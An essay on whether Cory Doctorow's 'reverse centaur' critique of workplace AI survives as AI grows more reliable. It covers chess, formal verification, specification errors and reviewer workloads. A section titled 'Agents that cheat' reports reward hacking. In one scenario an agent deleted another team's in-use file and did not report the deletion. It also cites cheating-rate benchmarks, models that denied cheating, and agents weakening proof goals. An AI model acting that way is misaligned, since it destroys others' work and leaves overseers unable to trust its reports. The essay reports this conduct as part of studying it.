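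Experienced workers may gain more later because there will be fewer of them. In *Be a Luddite*, a programmer who blogs as pragdave compares firms that dismiss junior developers to farmers eating their seed corn, since those firms will have to hire future senior staff from elsewhere at a high price. He offers no data, and the argument fails if AI can do senior work before the shortage arrives. If he is right, senior developers' pay will rise even if AI has not made them better at their jobs, because employers stopped training people who could have competed with them.

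## Does the argument hold as AI makes fewer mistakes?

Doctorow's claim about control holds up better than his predictions about AI's abilities. He expects AI to keep failing at the jobs employers buy it for, but it has become much better at many of them since he began writing about reverse centaurs. The claim that AI's gains go mainly to skilled users is also weaker where the output is reliable or easy to check. But even when the machine is nearly always right, a worker can have no say over the pace of work and still take the blame for its mistakes.

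### The critics' case

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It has also solved famous mathematical problems, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely alone for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Mathematicians had needed months to check the original 1995 proof.

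In the 2025 talk that Miessler quotes, Doctorow says the technology only calculates "the most probable word to go next". In the book he adds that more computing power won't turn a "word-guessing app" into a conscious superintelligence, just as no horse will "foal a locomotive". The first remark fairly describes how a language model produces text, but it doesn't settle what the model can do. A program that predicts each next line of a valid proof well enough will write a valid proof, and it doesn't need to be conscious to do that or to do someone's job.

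Miessler thinks Doctorow is repeating the mistake of people who dismissed the internet in the 1990s. He expects most jobs to disappear permanently, especially once robots improve, and he worries that anyone who believes AI is a passing scam won't prepare.

He also treats the reverse centaur as a stage in automation. In his example, Amazon's delivery workers started out driving a car. Next they will sit in a mostly automated one, then in a van that needs them only a little, and finally a robot will do the whole job. The reverse centaur appears about three-quarters of the way through this process.

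Doctorow instead expects the investment bubble to burst, employers to regret firing people, and cheap chips and free models to be left over for everyone. He could be right about the bubble but wrong about the technology, since the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many companies. Miessler's forecast isn't visible in the job figures yet either, since total employment in the ADP payroll data was still rising in mid-2026.

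### Code that works and code others can build on

Doctorow's best answer is in his July 2026 post on Pluralistic, which wasn't a reply to Miessler. He grants that AI can write plenty of running code and do "endless theorem-proving", but objects that such output may not be "accretive", meaning something other people can build on.

Kellan Elliott-McCrea, the engineer whose essay Doctorow discusses, borrowed the idea from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who uses "canonization" to mean turning a one-off computer proof into something general that fits with a shared library. That often requires changing the definitions, and sometimes the theorem. Doctorow says AI is "essentially useless" for this work, and that the AI industry devalues the people who do it. He and Elliott-McCrea also point out that AI companies depend on decades of well-made public code, and are using it up without adding to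 it.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, establishes that the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a community effort since 2024 to formalise the same proof, called it an "extraordinary" achievement. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the steps needs it in a general form with sensible definitions, which 13 million lines written to reach a single goal may not provide. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes the same problem on a smaller scale. A formal description written by AI can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, for instance because a definition works through a list from the inconvenient end.

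Doctorow gives no measurements, though, and "essentially useless" is a strong claim about a technology that changes every few months. The developers He and colleagues followed for more than two years didn't have to undo or repair more code after they started using AI. Elliott-McCrea also asks that code be legible to "humans and non-humans". If AI agents do most of the maintenance, code that a person finds baffling may be good enough for them. And many jobs, such as delivering parcels or reading X-rays, produce nothing that others build on.

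### Why computers stopped needing chess partners

Chess, where Doctorow's sense of "centaur" came from, is the obvious precedent. In the 2005 freestyle tournament, a person with a computer could still outplay a supercomputer, but by the late 2010s a person could add very little to the best programs. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat one of the strongest programs in the world.

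In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may consult any program, yet nearly all top-level games end in draws. Human judgement now seldom gives a player an edge over an opponent with the same software.

So in chess, a person could improve on the best program for less than twenty years. Other work may not follow the same timetable. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each one. Programming with good tests and mathematics with a proof checker come closest to these conditions, which may be why AI has advanced so fast in both. Neither a café owner in Kenya deciding whether to cut prices nor the AI advising her gets such feedback.

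Chess also shows that the two claims are separate. A grandmaster who prepares for a tournament with a program that would always beat them is still a centaur by Doctorow's definition, because they decide when to use it and what for. They don't need to be better than the program, or even able to correct it.

### When checking makes the result worse

Human partners can also do harm, because a person who overrules an AI is sometimes wrong. The earlier gain formula left this out. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the checker corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers, and the checker mistakenly overrules a share *f* of its right ones. The change in the share of right answers is

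$$p \cdot d - (1-p) \cdot f$$

so checking helps only while *p* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*).

In an invented example, an expert corrects 90% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. A novice corrects 40% and spoils 10%.

| Chance the AI is wrong | Right answers the expert adds, per 1,000 | Right answers the novice adds, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +164 | 0 |
| 5% | +26 | −75 |
| 2% | −2 | −90 |

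A novice who expects this can accept whatever the AI produces. That novice is 164 answers behind the expert when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 26 behind at 5%, and slightly ahead at 2%. This is the most direct way that better AI weakens the claim that its gains go mainly to skilled users.

When missed errors do more harm, the expert stays useful at lower AI error rates. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as turning a right answer into a wrong one, the expert is worth having until the AI is wrong only about 0.2% of the time. The example also assumes that the expert keeps catching errors and spoiling right answers at the same rates. As AI improves, it makes fewer easy mistakes, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder for anyone to spot.

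### Tasks that neither could do alone

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming problems. They wrote 45 types of problem with unclear requirements, diagrams to interpret or old, poorly documented code, and added tedious parts that would slow down anyone working by hand. They recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI coding tools. Each person attempted four tasks, two with GitHub Copilot and two without AI, with up to an hour per task. The AI working alone was Claude Sonnet 4.

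| Difficulty | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| All tasks | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved completely. People solved 17 of 90 tasks by themselves and 28 of 90 with AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, and 12 of the 15 best performers said they had done so.

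The comparison with AI alone proves much less, because Luo and colleagues excluded any type of problem that the AI could already do. They kept a type only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its examples and each of the leading models at most 10%. They also tested models available in July 2025, which are now old. They say that the need for a person depends on the model, and that later agents may solve some of these tasks alone. If someone reran the study every year on the same problems, the last two columns would show whether programming is following the same path as chess.

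### Letting a machine do the checking

Doctorow's argument about vigilance assumes that a tired person has to find the AI's mistakes, but in some fields a computer can do it. Formal verification means stating exactly what a program must do and then proving mathematically that it does it. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step fails. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well. It doesn't matter if they invent nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

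Until recently, this took too much work for all but a few projects. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took years of expert work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work, a joint project with the company Theorem, took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

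The proofs start from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try every input. At 239 points where the tests enter the libraries, the proofs show that the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 megabytes.

The guarantee is also limited to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so a photo library could pass and still turn every picture upside down.

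Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties for Signal, the encrypted messaging system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, showing for example that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe how the processor works and what "secure" means. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person could read those 26,000 lines in about 130 hours. Reading the full proof would take more than sixteen working years, but nobody needs to, because the proof checker has already verified it.

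### Did they prove the right thing?

The checker can't tell whether those 26,000 lines are right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide the problem in two. The formal description may not match the real program, and the property proved may not be the one anybody wanted. (They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in people worrying about this, but their examples are convincing.)

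In one example, researchers asked an AI to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The AI added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof of the false claim.

In another case, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude essentially repeated the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with how Etcd works. The leading models' descriptions of this kind were almost always grammatical but scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

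AI reviewers don't fully solve this. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude kept getting the order of logical conditions wrong. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is much weaker than "one key opens every lock", but the two look almost the same in symbols. The team now recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to AI.

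Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He is optimistic about the technique, but notes that earlier verified systems earned their reputation partly through years of peer review and still had bugs. AI produces proofs too fast for that kind of review. For some software, such as user interfaces, nobody can write down what "correct" means.

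That leaves experts with a smaller job that still needs a lot of skill. They no longer search millions of lines of code for mistakes, but they have to know what the program is for and what an attacker might try, and notice when an assumption is false. Beginners will find this harder to fake than an ordinary review. This supports the modest version of the skill claim, that people need discernment to do good work others depend on.

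The stronger claim, that experts gain from AI and novices mostly don't, holds up less well. Before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Anthropic says Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the problem. Sumner persisted and left the mathematics to Claude. He would still have needed a mathematician or a proof checker to find out whether the result was true.

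### Agents that cheat

An AI can also finish a task by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. This is harder to catch than a mistake because the result looks like success. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

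| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The cheating rates come from test scenarios, and agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work. But the rates vary enormously, even among models from the same company, so "AI makes fewer mistakes now" is true of only some of the products employers buy. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

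Proof checkers help here, but only if the agent can't change what it has to prove. An agent that gets credit for finishing a proof can weaken the statement until the proof is easy. (Succinct's team looked for shortcuts of this kind from Claude and found none.)

Rare cheating is also a problem for the person supervising the model. At 0.8%, a reviewer would get about one case in every 125 runs, and it would look like good work. Doctorow's airport screeners have the same problem with guns, which are also rare. At 62.8%, the reviewer would quickly learn not to trust the model's work and could reasonably refuse to use it if the employer allowed that, but the worker responsible for the result often has no say in which model the company buys.

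### Fewer mistakes, more blame

Doctorow's strongest examples of reverse centaurs involve machines that work well. The conveyor belt in *I Love Lucy* never drops a chocolate, and the warehouse robots bring pickers the right items. The pickers' problems are the speed and the penalties, which better robots would not reduce.

A more reliable AI can make a reviewer's position worse. Suppose an employee reviews 50 pieces of AI work a week, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and the employee has time to catch nine errors in ten. One error a week gets through. Then the company buys an AI that is wrong only 2% of the time and raises the workload to 500 pieces. The employee has to hurry and catches only four errors in ten, so six errors a week get through.

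The company is better off because it gets ten times the work and its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.2%. Its customers are better off too, because each piece of work is less likely to contain an error. But even if the AI is good at the job, the employee's name is now on six failures a week instead of one. Whether that is fair depends on terms such as whether the company considers the reviewer's time when it sets the quota, and whether it accepts responsibility for errors that a hurried person was bound to miss.

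Doctorow's account of where reverse centaurs come from does depend on AI making mistakes. In the July post he writes that employers will use "defective chatbots" and keep a few frightened survivors to correct them. If the chatbots stop being defective, employers need fewer people to correct them, and Miessler's sequence continues to its end. Once a robot replaces a driver, the driver is no longer a reverse centaur, and a rule about who sets the pace of work doesn't help them.

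Some people will keep their jobs even after AI can do the main task, because insurers want a licensed doctor's signature or because a self-driving van still can't carry a parcel upstairs. Others will stay because someone has to decide what the machine should prove. Those workers can still bargain over how fast they work and who is blamed for mistakes. The rest should bargain while their employers still need them, which may not be for long. In chess, human partners improved on the computer's play for less than two decades.
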